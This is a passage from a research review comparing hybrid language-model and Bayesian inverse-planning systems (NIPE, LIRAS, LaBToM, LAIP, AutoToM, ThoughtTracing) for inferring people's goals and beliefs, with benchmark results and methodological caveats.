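In words, there is some key that Alice has and that is red. The notation comes from the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format for planners. GPT-3.5 also has to write the rule for unlocking a door. The examples in its prompt cover only the ordinary rule, which requires the key and the door to share a color:

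`(exists (?c - color) (and (iscolor ?k ?c) (iscolor ?d ?c)))`

For Alice's game it has to reverse this condition, for instance by putting "not" in front.

NIPE then generates a map that fits the description and runs a planner for each trophy. Suppose that the three keys are equally far away, that fetching a useless key wastes three steps, that the trophies are equally likely at first, and that β = 1. The calculation then looks like this:

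| Trophy | Useful first keys | Probability of taking the red key | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | yellow, red | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Silver | green, yellow, red | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Bronze | green, yellow | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Alice probably doesn't want the bronze trophy, since a red key can't open its red door. Her choice is much weaker evidence about whether she wants the gold or the silver one.

### Walking past the silver trophy

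Ying and colleagues recruited 46 people to rate 18 of these stories and excluded six raters who mostly disagreed with the majority. NIPE's answers correlated with the average ratings at 0.93. The correlation was 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 when they were asked directly. GPT-3.5 also wrote NIPE's code, so the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.93 with the same language model when a planner did the inference.

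GPT-4 had particular trouble with the reversed rule about colors. In one story, Alice picks up a yellow key, the gold and silver trophies are behind a yellow door, and the bronze trophy is behind a red one. GPT-4 rated gold and silver 6 out of 7 and bronze 1, explaining that she could now open the yellow door.

It also made mistakes when there were no keys or doors. In another story, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver trophy is three steps south, and the bronze trophy is five steps south. She walks four steps south. People and NIPE chose bronze as her goal, because she had walked past the silver trophy, but both language models chose silver.

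Silver is a reasonable answer until the last step. In NIPE's prior, players prefer trophies that take less effort to get. After three steps, Alice is on the silver trophy's square, and silver leads bronze by 0.60 to 0.40 if picking up a trophy takes as much effort as a step and β = 1. She then keeps walking south, which a player who wanted silver would do only 9 percent of the time and a player who wanted bronze would do 71 percent of the time. This fourth step raises the probability of bronze to 0.84.

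The setup of the comparison with GPT-4 favors NIPE, though. Both language models date from March 2023, and the prompt didn't ask them to reason before answering. They also got no examples, while NIPE's translator got two or three from the same game.

### A new model for each situation

NIPE handles one game and accepts only text. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to pictures and several kinds of task. Its system, LIRAS, writes a new formal model for each situation.

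LIRAS uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and fast Google model, for all the reading and coding. Gemini first turns the instructions into rules for the environment. It then specifies whether the agent can see everything, which goals and beliefs the agent might have, and how much effort its actions might take. Next, Gemini reads each frame of an animation one grid square at a time. The program compares successive frames to work out what the agent did, and an inverse planner scores every combination of goals, beliefs, preferences and costs.

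Reading square by square is slow, but Gemini was unreliable at reading whole scenes. When asked to narrate a clip in which the player walks up and turns right, it described the player moving down one square and back up.

The tests used 235 animations. In 78 of them, the hungry student from the earlier experiments looks for a food truck. In another 47, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to reach a space station and can pick up packages on the way. The observer has to judge how much the astronaut values each package and how hard each terrain is to cross. The other 110 show players collecting keys to reach a gem, under five sets of rules.

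The table gives correlations with human judgments. In "Gemini with model", Gemini received the finished formal description but answered the question itself, without the planner. The last column shows how well the ratings of half the volunteers matched those of the other half.

| | Gemini alone | Gemini with model | o3 | LIRAS | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 | – |
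| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 | – |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 | – |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Gems: ordinary keys | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gems: key and door differ in color | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
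| Gems: two players cooperating | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash averages 0.17 alone and 0.24 with the formal description, while LIRAS, which uses a planner, averages 0.77. A good description therefore does little to help a model like Gemini 2.0 Flash without the planner. GPT-4o never scored above 0.40 on any measure.

LIRAS has a smaller advantage over o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which averages 0.63 and beats LIRAS on three of the nine measures. On the gem puzzles, o3 is clearly behind only when keys are reusable. Ying and colleagues didn't give o3 the formal description of the situation, so it is unclear whether a strong reasoning model would still need a planner if it had a good one. None of these hybrid studies tested a model newer than o3.

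In one clip, making the keys reusable moved o3's answer in the wrong direction. The player walks up and then turns right, away from some nearby keys on the left. If each key works only once, people and LIRAS rate gem B, which needs no key, as the player's most likely goal. If keys are reusable, a single key on the right opens both doors on the way to gem A, and people and LIRAS rate A and B about equally likely. o3 rated A and B similarly likely with single-use keys but favored B with reusable keys.

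On the food truck scenarios, the model that Baker and colleagues built by hand scored 0.91 for desires, which is higher than LIRAS, and 0.78 for beliefs, which is about the same. The comparison is rough because the 78 scenarios apparently include the five that Baker and colleagues excluded. LIRAS seems to lose some agreement about desires, but it doesn't need an expert to build the model.

### What "might" and "must" mean

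*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents LaBToM, a system that judges how plausible a claim about someone's beliefs is, given what that person has done. An example of such a claim is "she thinks the coffee might be in that cupboard".

The setting is another maze with gems and locked doors, but this time boxes hide some of the keys, and the player may be wrong about what is in them. A language model translates each English sentence into a formula. "The player believes that box 3 is empty" becomes

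`believes(player, formula(empty(box3)))`

The formula is true if the player thinks box 3 is at least 75 percent likely to be empty. Other words have other thresholds, such as 20 percent for "might" and 95 percent for "must".

The inverse planner calculates how well every combination of goal, initial belief and key arrangement explains the player's moves. The sentence's score is the probability of those moves if the sentence is true, divided by the sum of their probabilities if it is true and if it is false. If the moves have a probability of 0.6 when the sentence is true and 0.2 when it is false, the score is 0.75. If they are equally likely in both cases, the score is 0.5.

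In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, which is some evidence that they think it is empty. They then find box 2 empty and head back toward box 3. Both people and LaBToM become less confident that the player now believes box 3 is empty. Their confidence that the player believed this at the start falls less, since the player may have thought box 3 was only a worse bet than box 2.

Volunteers wrote the sentences, and about 200 other people rated them. The table gives correlations with those ratings.

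| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 |
| LaBToM, player heads straight for the gem without planning for keys | 0.40 |
| LaBToM, player always knows where the keys are | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 |

GPT-4o performed best when its prompt included a picture, a written account of the moves, and people's ratings of four other sentences about the same maze. Even then, it often gave high ratings to claims that people found implausible.

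An earlier version of the system, in Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, also assumed that the player knew where the keys were. Its correlation with people's ratings of belief statements was 0.92 in puzzles designed around that assumption, but with the same assumption, the correlation was 0.10 in the later puzzles, where players could be mistaken.

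The researchers chose LaBToM's thresholds to fit the human ratings, which could have inflated its score. When they instead searched a limited range for the thresholds that fit worst, the correlation was still 0.71. The thresholds may matter so little partly because LaBToM represents beliefs coarsely. To keep the calculation manageable, it builds each initial belief from three equal parts, so the player can give a claim about a box a probability of only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 at first, and 0, 1/2 or 1 after ruling out one part. "Likely" (70 percent), "believes" (75 percent) and "must" (95 percent) therefore all require the player to be certain.

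Even with such coarse beliefs, the largest mazes had more than 5,000 combinations to check, which took up to 20 seconds per action. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses programs instead of a planner. A language model writes candidate programs for the agent's behavior, and Bayesian inference weighs them by how well they predict the agent's actions.

### A missing "not"

A planner can't check whether the description it receives is correct. Suppose GPT-3.5 copies the ordinary unlocking rule into Alice's game without reversing it. The code still runs, but the planner works from a rule that a red key opens a red door. Under the same assumptions as before, the computed probability that Alice wants the bronze trophy rises from 0.03 to 0.63. The output gives exact probabilities in both cases and doesn't indicate the error.

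NIPE and LIRAS both reject code that is invalid or won't run, and ask the language model to try again. These checks catch syntax errors such as a missing bracket, but can easily overlook errors in meaning, such as an omitted "not". Ying and colleagues report that LIRAS needed several checks and repeated attempts, and that some of its models and scene descriptions contained invented details. They don't report how often translation failed in either system.

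The LaBToM paper measured translation accuracy by comparing the system's translations of 125 sentences with translations the researchers had made by hand. The translator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with a grammar that prevented it from writing badly formed formulas. It got 91 percent of the sentences right, counting reasonable alternatives as correct, but only 69 percent without the grammar. Using the hand translations instead raised LaBToM's correlation with people's ratings from 0.76 to 0.81.

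The choice of formal language made an even bigger difference. When Llama had to write out the probability comparisons directly, instead of using words like "believes", it got only 42 percent right even with a grammar. One of these translations turned "The player believes that box 3 is empty" into a claim that the player believes this and the box really is empty. The formula is well formed, but it can't describe a false belief because it is false whenever the box isn't empty.

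Newer models translate better. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested models on goals for video game testing and found that the models were often highly accurate, though some made syntax errors or subtler errors such as false positives.

A perfect translation can also fail if the formal language defines a word differently from the people who use it. LaBToM defines knowledge as true belief, as does *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), which reuses LaBToM's formal language, but people seem to expect more than true belief. When a player walks confidently toward box 3 but hasn't opened it, people tend to say that the player doesn't know what is inside, while LaBToM tends to give the opposite answer. For claims about what the player knew at the start, its correlation with people's judgments was only 0.31, even with hand translations.

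Researchers still have to supply a good deal by hand. In NIPE, they wrote the game's other actions themselves and let GPT-3.5 change only the unlocking rule. LaBToM starts from mazes already in symbolic form and needs 36 example translations. LIRAS needs only one general set of prompts, including a toy example, but it is limited to grids. Its instructions have to list every action the agent can take and state facts that people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through buildings. Without that fact, the planner would predict that the hungry student will walk straight through the building to see the hidden parking spot, and would treat his detour around it as a series of mistakes.

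The candidate goals also come from the material the researchers provide. The stories name three trophies, and the mazes show four gems. A language model that copies these into code doesn't have to come up with possible goals itself, as it would if it were inferring what a stranger in a kitchen was doing.

### When the model disagrees with people

All the correlations for NIPE, LIRAS and LaBToM measure agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about the agent. Ying and colleagues chose this measure for LIRAS because, they argue, probabilistic judgments about other minds have no "ground-truth" answer. No single case can show whether 70 percent was the right probability, but the gem puzzles can have a correct goal. In the LaBToM experiment, participants earned a bonus for picking the gem the player was after. The researchers could have used the same answers to check how often the model's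 top choice was correct, and whether goals it gave a probability of 80 percent were correct about 80 percent of the time.

Scoring a model by its agreement with people can even penalize it for reasoning better than they do. In one maze, the player opens box 1 first, and it later becomes clear that they were looking for a red key. This implies that they thought the key was most likely in box 1. LaBToM therefore gives a zero to the claim that the player initially thought a red key was most likely in box 2. People rated this claim low at first and then raised their ratings, apparently because they missed the implication. This difference lowers LaBToM's correlation with the human ratings.

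## What happens when the language model itself proposes the goals and judges the actions?

In NIPE and LIRAS, a language model describes the scene and a planner works out what an agent with each goal would do. This works when someone can state the rules of the agent's world, as in a maze with keys and doors, but no planner has rules for how a colleague chooses her lunch. A second kind of hybrid method relies on the language model for that knowledge. The model proposes goals the agent might have, estimates how likely each action would be under each goal, or does both. The method then combines the estimates arithmetically using Bayes' rule.

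LAIP (LLM-augmented inverse planning), the method of Gelpí and colleagues, has the language model first list hypotheses about the agent's preferences and then judge actions under each one. At every step, LAIP describes the agent's situation and asks the model, in a separate call for each hypothesis, what someone with those preferences would do next. After the agent acts, the program multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability that the model gave to that action. The results, scaled to add up to 1, become the priors for the next step. The model only has to predict what someone would do, not infer the cause of an action.

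### The closed restaurant

The main test resembles the food-truck experiments. A man can eat at a Chinese, Mexican or Japanese restaurant, but from where he starts he can see only the Chinese one. Restaurants are almost always open, but he can't be sure about the other two until he gets closer. He walks on until he sees the Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, turns back and eats at the Chinese one. The Mexican restaurant was open too, so he apparently likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. In a second version he takes the same path even though the Japanese restaurant is open, which fits no clear order of preference.

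Suppose an observer considers three hypotheses, equally likely at first, and a language model supplies these probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Walks on past the Chinese restaurant | Turns back, Japanese closed | Turns back, Japanese open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Chinese first | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No fixed preference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the products for the three hypotheses are 0.72, 0.045 and 0.15, so the first has a posterior of 0.79. If it is open, the first product falls to 0.018, so "no fixed preference" has the highest posterior, 0.70, and the first hypothesis has 0.08.

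In the actual experiment, GPT-4o wrote a list of 20 hypotheses, and every method started with equal priors over that list. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, LAIP gave the correct order a probability of 48.4 percent. GPT-4o gave it 1.2 percent when asked directly and 11.9 percent with a single step-by-step prompt. ReAct and Reflexion, two general methods for making language models reason in stages, gave it 3.7 and 0.3 percent. Both became more confident that the man liked Chinese food best, as if the last place he went must be the one he wanted.

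With the Japanese restaurant open, LAIP lowered the probability of that order to 0.3 percent. It gave 41.8 percent to three hypotheses about weak or changeable preferences, including one that he chooses at random. The plain prompt gave those three 12.6 percent, slightly less than the 15 percent they started with.

### Who does the multiplying?

LAIP's advantage could come from asking about each hypothesis, using separate calls, or doing the arithmetic outside the language model. To find out, Gelpí and colleagues ran seven language models on ten walks through the same building. The table shows how the results correlate with those of a formal Bayesian model, which assumes that the walker expects each restaurant to be open with 95 percent probability and moves at random 1 percent of the time.

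| | LAIP, arithmetic applies Bayes' rule | LAIP, language model applies it | All of LAIP's steps in one prompt | Ordinary step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 |
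| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The language model estimates the likelihoods the same way in the first two columns, and only the last step differs. GPT-3.5 falls from 0.62 to about zero when it has to apply Bayes' rule itself. Its estimates of what people would do were evidently useful, but it couldn't combine them across 20 hypotheses.

GPT-4o can do the arithmetic, so doing it outside the model gains nothing. GPT-4o's correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.80 when a single prompt spells out LAIP's steps. Most of the improvement therefore comes from telling the model which questions to consider, and a model that already considers them unprompted might gain little from LAIP.

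The researchers ran each combination of walk, model and method only five times. Doing the arithmetic outside the language model gave the right hypotheses a statistically significant increase in probability only for Mixtral and Gemma 2. The comparison with the formal model also favors LAIP, because both reason by the same rule, and the researchers collected no human ratings for this task.

### Four lunches

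A restaurant walk offers few possible actions, so Gelpí and colleagues also tried a more open-ended case. Carol has to book a restaurant for Alice's surprise birthday party and tries to work out Alice's tastes from four lunches. Alice is another language model with known preferences, so the test has a correct answer. At three of the lunches, Alice can't eat what she likes. At one, she is in a small town with only burgers, coffee and donuts, and at another she feels sick and needs something plain. She follows her tastes only once, when she picks Thai food.

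LAIP gave a combined probability of 37 percent to the hypotheses that Alice likes Thai or Indian food, both of which she does like. The plain prompt gave those hypotheses 5 percent, and gave 62 percent to the hypotheses that she likes comfort food, affordable meals or simple home cooking. LAIP did better because it estimates what a person with each preference would do in that town. Someone who loves Thai food would eat a burger there too, so the burger is hardly evidence of Alice's tastes.

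The language model predicts six possible actions in each scene, and Alice's actual meal may not be among them. LAIP measures how similar the description of her meal is to each prediction, then converts the similarities into weights with an exponential formula. As published, this formula understates the difference between good and poor matches. If the meal has a similarity of 0.9 to one prediction and 0.4 to each of the other five, the near-perfect match gets a weight of only 0.25. This may help explain why LAIP ended up so undecided, with 19 percent for Thai food, 19 percent for Indian and 15 percent for Mexican.

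### Where the prior comes from

A list written by a language model contains assumptions even when every entry starts with the same probability. Three of the 20 entries describe plain food (comfort food, affordable meals and home cooking), so plain food starts with a probability of 15 percent, while Thai food has one entry and starts with 5 percent. The entries also overlap. Alice could be a "foodie", a fan of spicy food and a Thai food enthusiast at once, but the program treats these as rival explanations.

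In LAIP, the language model can also assign each hypothesis its own prior. This uses the model's information about people, but Gelpí and colleagues warn that it may also introduce stereotypes. For example, if a woman's Greek surname leads the model to assign a high prior to her wanting Greek food, that hypothesis may stay probable after several lunches that give little evidence either way.

In household tasks, a language model's plausibility judgments can rule out silly goals. In *MindZero*, Zhang and colleagues use a language model's scores for how plausible each goal is as a prior, and putting an apple in the dishwasher scores very low. They found that the prior also rules out goals that are too broad. For example, the goal of moving every object in the apartment would explain why a woman picks up a plate, but it would also explain her picking up anything else.

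A properly calculated likelihood would already count against such a goal. If she wants a plate and a fork, the chance that she picks up the plate first is about one in two, compared with one in 20 if she wants all 20 objects. A language model that mainly checks whether the action fits the goal will give both goals a high likelihood, so the prior has to correct the error. When the researchers removed this prior from a household assistant they had trained with it, the assistant's speedup fell only slightly, from 19.1 to 17.0 percent.

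### Help or hindrance

Two earlier methods give the language model less freedom. One is BIP-ALM, which Jin and colleagues created along with *MMToM-QA*, the benchmark in which a person searches an apartment. They defined by hand how BIP-ALM represents the scene and the person's beliefs and goals. The hypotheses come from the question's possible answers, and a language model fine-tuned for the task judges how well each one explains the actions.

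Shi and colleagues designed LIMP for *MuMA-ToM*, their benchmark of 900 questions about scenes with several people. LIMP represents beliefs and goals in ordinary language instead of symbols and can handle one person's beliefs about another's goal. Both methods still assume that a goal is to find an object and a belief is about where that object is.

The questions in *MuMA-ToM* are about what someone believes, what they want in relation to another person, and what they think the other person wants. Suppose Anna tells Ben that the milk is in the fridge when it isn't. She may be trying to help him but be mistaken, or she may know where the milk is and be trying to hinder him. Her words fit both cases, so an observer has to work out what she had seen.

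BIP-ALM, which models only one person, answers 33.9 percent of these questions correctly. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 63.6 percent for GPT-4o alone, 76.6 percent for LIMP, and 81.4 percent for its own method, also called AutoToM, which has no design specific to the benchmark. The method beats GPT-4o by only 3 percentage points on questions about beliefs, but by 20 on goals and 31 on beliefs about someone else's goal.

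### Roses and a monkey

AutoToM automatically selects which unknowns to include in its calculation. In one of its test stories, a florist named Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses. A monkey nibbles the petals without her noticing, and she starts arranging the roses in a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh.

The program begins with the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes. It isn't clear whether she noticed the damage, so the program gives each possibility a probability of 0.50. It then adds her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew a monkey had chewed, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97.

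The language model proposes a few values for each unknown and estimates every probability in the chain, such as how likely Kavya would be to use the roses given what she believes and wants. The program discards values that the language model considers very unlikely, then does the sums. It scores the result as

U = −H − 0.02 × n

where H is the entropy of the answer (a measure of uncertainty, highest when all answers are equally likely) and n is the number of unknown mental states in the calculation. If U is below −0.693, the program adds another unknown. If that doesn't help enough, it goes one action further back in the story. The threshold is the uncertainty of an even choice between two answers. With three unknowns, the program therefore stops as soon as one of two answers reaches about 67 percent, which isn't very demanding.

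AutoToM starts from the last action. One question in *MMToM-QA* asks whether Mark, who is searching a kitchen and about to open the microwave, thinks the salmon he wants is inside. The last of his 23 actions is enough to give a probability of 0.998. Relying on the last action is risky for questions about goals, where the places someone has searched and left are often the best evidence. Yet the earlier actions add little to AutoToM's accuracy on this benchmark. It scores 74.3 percent when it considers only the last action, 75.5 percent normally, and 76.5 percent when it considers all of them.

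### Four thoughts at a time

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), which showed how far apart scores on belief and goal questions can be, also proposes a different method, called ThoughtTracing. The method goes through a story step by step and keeps four hypotheses, written in plain English, about what a person is thinking.

After each action, the language model rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis. It chooses one of six phrases, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". Kim and colleagues found that this worked better than calculating the likelihood from the model's internal word probabilities.

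Suppose one hypothesis gets 90 percent and the other three get 10 percent each. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.75 for the first and about 0.08 for each of the others. A standard estimate of how many hypotheses still carry substantial weight, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 1.7 out of 4. When this number gets too low, the program draws four hypotheses from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so the leading hypothesis would fill three of the four places on average. When the hypotheses become too similar, the language model paraphrases them, which varies the wording but doesn't bring back ideas the program has dropped.

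ThoughtTracing inserts a summary of the person's likely thoughts after each step of the story, then leaves the language model to answer the question from the annotated story. On 200 text questions from *MMToM-QA*, this raised GPT-4o's score on beliefs from 74.5 to 93.1 percent when combined with step-by-step reasoning, but its score on goals only from 39.8 to 42.9. Without the step-by-step reasoning, goal scores fell for all four models tested. The best goal score with the method was 46.9 percent, from Gemini 1.5 Pro, still worse than guessing. The traced thoughts are mostly about where the person expects to find things, so the language model still has to infer the goal from those beliefs by itself.

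### The price of an answer

All of these methods call the language model many times. LAIP needs one call per hypothesis per move, so a walk of four moves with 20 hypotheses takes 80 calls. On *MMToM-QA*, AutoToM made about 31 calls to GPT-4o per question and used about 14,400 tokens. Considering every action would have taken 117 calls and 57,200 tokens. When AutoToM kept unlikely hypotheses instead of discarding them, it was about as accurate across five benchmarks but used 53 percent more tokens.

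Long reasoning by a single model can require even more computation. Zhang and colleagues report in *MindZero* that Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, needed about 2,660 trillion operations per question with thinking turned on. With the same model, ThoughtTracing needed about 2,100 trillion and AutoToM about 390 trillion. AutoToM was also the most accurate of the three, at 67.5 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for ThoughtTracing and 54.0 percent for the model thinking on its own. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless left both hybrid methods, AutoToM and ThoughtTracing, out of their tests of real-time assistance because the methods were too slow.

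### Beliefs that change and beliefs that are wrong

Gelpí and colleagues report results for the four kinds of goal question in *MMToM-QA*.

| | True belief (%) | False belief (%) | Updated belief (%) | Future action (%) | All goal questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.8 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 68.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 42.7 | 34.0 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, text only | 77.3 | 68.0 | 30.7 | 70.7 | 61.7 |
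| LAIP with GPT-4 | 78.4 | 46.6 | 80.4 | 64.3 | 67.5 |

LAIP's biggest gain is on updated beliefs, where GPT-4 was almost always wrong. Suppose Emily is equally likely to want the cupcake in the microwave or something else. She goes to the microwave, which has a probability of 0.9 if she wants the cupcake and 0.2 if she doesn't. She then sees the cupcake and walks away, which has a probability of 0.02 if she wants it and 0.9 if she doesn't. The products are 0.018 and 0.18, so the probability that she wants the cupcake is 0.09. Her walking away always affects the result because the calculation multiplies the probabilities of all her actions, and one very small probability is enough to make a hypothesis unlikely.

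On questions about false beliefs, LAIP hardly improves on GPT-4 and trails BIP-ALM by 21 points. The most likely reason is that BIP-ALM explicitly represents what the person believes, while LAIP on this task relies on GPT-4 to account for those beliefs when predicting actions. If GPT-4 has the information that there is no cupcake in the cabinets, it may predict that someone who wants a cupcake wouldn't go there, even if that person believes there is one inside. The likelihood is then wrong, and so is the posterior that Bayes' rule computes from it.

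The two methods also use different language models. GPT-J is much weaker than GPT-4, but the version in BIP-ALM was trained for this task, so the comparison doesn't show which way of dividing up the work is better. Comparing AutoToM with GPT-4o alone is cleaner, because both use the same model. AutoToM raises GPT-4o's score from 32.3 to 62.3 percent on goal questions and from 55.7 to 88.7 percent on belief questions.

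### One burrito, two people

In the examples so far, the language model proposes goals or thoughts. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (September 2026), Chen, Thomas and colleagues had the language model propose actions that people could have taken but didn't.

Alice and Bob buy a burrito from a food truck and take turns biting it. Most observers would guess that they are a couple or close friends, but that guess depends on what else they could have done. If they could easily have cut the burrito in half, sharing bites suggests that they don't mind each other's saliva. If the only knife was at another truck, they may just have been too hungry to go and get it.

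A language model (Llama 3.3 70B) lists a few such alternatives for each story and rates every action on how well it satisfies the pair's desire, how much effort it takes, and how personally exposing it is. A fixed formula then gives the value of each action:

value = desire × satisfaction − effort − exposure × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Each of the three terms also has a weight, and γ controls how quickly closeness reduces discomfort. The researchers fitted the weights and γ to people's judgments. The noisy-rational rule converts the values into probabilities, and Bayes' rule then uses those probabilities to make the inference.

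Suppose the burrito is worth 2 to the pair and leaving without it is worth 0. Cutting it subtracts 1 if there is a knife at hand and 3 if there isn't. Sharing bites subtracts 3 for coworkers, because of discomfort, and nothing for a couple. With a knife at hand, the noisy-rational rule at β = 1 gives sharing bites a probability of 0.67 for a couple and 0.09 for coworkers. If couples and coworkers are equally common, the probability that two people who share bites are a couple is 0.88. Without a knife, coworkers are more likely to share bites, so the probability falls to 0.80.

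In six experiments, 1,554 people in the United States read stories like this and judged how much the pair wanted something, how close they were, or how hard the alternative would have been. The stories also covered sharing earbuds, sleeping under one blanket and comparing salaries. The model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with the average changes in people's judgments. Without the discomfort term, the predictions barely changed with the relationship. Weights fitted only to stories about food still produced a correlation of 0.98 on the other stories.

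These correlations are very high, but they are between averages, and Chen and colleagues adjusted how the model weighs alternatives after seeing where its first version went wrong. They compared the full model only with simpler versions of itself, so it is unclear how well Llama would have done by answering the questions directly. As with NIPE and LIRAS, the correlations measure agreement with observers, not accuracy.

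The language model's ratings also depend on local customs. The researchers told it to answer as a regular US adult and note that language models mostly reflect Western norms. In a place where everyone eats from a common dish, someone relying on the same ratings would mistake coworkers for close friends.

### Borrowed expectations

Doing the arithmetic outside the language model leaves any errors in the model's numbers uncorrected. The models that Liu and colleagues tested with gambles overestimated how rational people are. A hybrid method that gets its likelihoods from such a model will build that overestimate into every step.

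The errors also multiply with each observed action. Suppose people who want coffee step toward the kitchen 70 percent of the time, and people who want something else do so 30 percent of the time. A language model that overestimates how consistently people act might put these figures at 95 and 5 percent. Starting from even odds, three steps toward the kitchen should raise the odds in favor of coffee to about 13 to 1, but the program calculates 6,859 to 1. If the person then steps the other way, the correct odds fall to about 5 to 1, while the program's odds are still 361 to 1.

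LAIP's close match with the formal model doesn't answer the objection, though Gelpí and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring because similar models have matched human judgments well. The walker in their formal model makes a random move only 1 percent of the time, so GPT-4o could match the model closely by also giving mistakes a very low probability.

ThoughtTracing's coarse scale gives it some protection. The top phrase stands for around 90 percent and the bottom one for less than 10, which keeps the language model from assigning near-certainty to any single action. The burrito model goes further. Its language model rates effort and exposure, but the researchers use human data to estimate how much these matter, so it depends less on the language model's assumptions about how people choose. But the data come from observers, who can also overrate other people's rationality.

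A better check would be to give people goals, record what they do, and compare the language model's estimated probability of each action with how often people take it. If the model assigns a probability of 95 percent to actions that people take 70 percent of the time, the researchers could correct its estimates before multiplying them.

### When the person is a planner

Another concern is that the people in these tests may be simulated. If a planner generates their behavior, a method that assumes behavior comes from planning is already right about how they act. A high score would then be weak evidence of how well the method would work on real people, who get distracted, change their minds and forget what they came for.

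In *AutoToM*, Zhang and colleagues list both *MMToM-QA* and *MuMA-ToM* as procedurally generated, which means that software rather than a human actor produced the behavior. That label doesn't specify how the software chose each action. *MindZero* is more explicit about how its simulated characters choose theirs. In its household experiments, a planner controls the characters and knows their goal. In its grid world, the simulated person follows the noisy-rational rule over shortest paths with β = 100, and takes a random action 15 percent of the time in the tests. Apart from those random actions, this person's behavior very closely matches what Bayesian inverse planning assumes.

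Two results also suggest indirectly that *MMToM-QA* favors planning methods. When AutoToM had to use the standard model of a planner with limited information (a POMDP) for every question, its score on that benchmark rose from 75.5 to 79.8 percent, while its score on *MuMA-ToM* fell from 81.4 to 50.8 percent. AutoToM also leads GPT-4o by 31.5 points on *MMToM-QA* but by only 4.5 on BigToM, the collection of short stories that includes the one about Kavya.

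Even that small lead may be partly due to faulty questions. Kim and colleagues asked 510 people to recheck 600 BigToM scenarios and kept only the 249 with more than 90 percent agreement. GPT-4o scored 98 percent on those on its own, so a hybrid method had almost no room to improve the score.

The hybrid scores are still informative. People answer 74 percent of the goal questions in *MMToM-QA* correctly without being told how the software works, so the behavior must make sense to a human observer. GPT-4 still got most of those questions wrong. The stories are also much longer than those in BigToM, which could explain some of the difference. But the size of the hybrid advantage on *MMToM-QA* is a poor guide to how large it would be with real behavior. Recordings of people who think aloud while they work, like those in *GUIDE*, would be a better test.

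### Does the advantage survive better models?

The hybrid methods had their largest successes with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which don't reason at length before answering. In *MindZero*, Zhang and colleagues also ran two of these methods with newer models. The table compares the results with the scores of the same models alone on *MMToM-QA*, with belief and goal questions combined.

| | Alone, no thinking (%) | Alone, thinking (%) | With ThoughtTracing (%) | With AutoToM (%) |
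|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2* | – | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 45.0 | 54.5 | 54.7 |

*Amount of reasoning not reported.

AutoToM still helps every model, but it beats GPT-5.2 with thinking by only 3 points, or 18 of the 600 questions, which could easily be chance. Language models alone have improved much more than AutoToM has. GPT-4o scored 44.0 percent alone in the earlier tests and GPT-5.2 with thinking scores 73.5, while replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in AutoToM raised its score only from 75.5 to 76.5. This fits the restaurant results, where GPT-4o benefited more from instructions on what to consider than from help with the arithmetic. A reasoning model may already work through some of those steps without instructions.

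The advantage is clearer for Qwen3-235B, which gains nothing from thinking and 13 points from AutoToM. Gemini 3 Flash with AutoToM has the highest score in the table.

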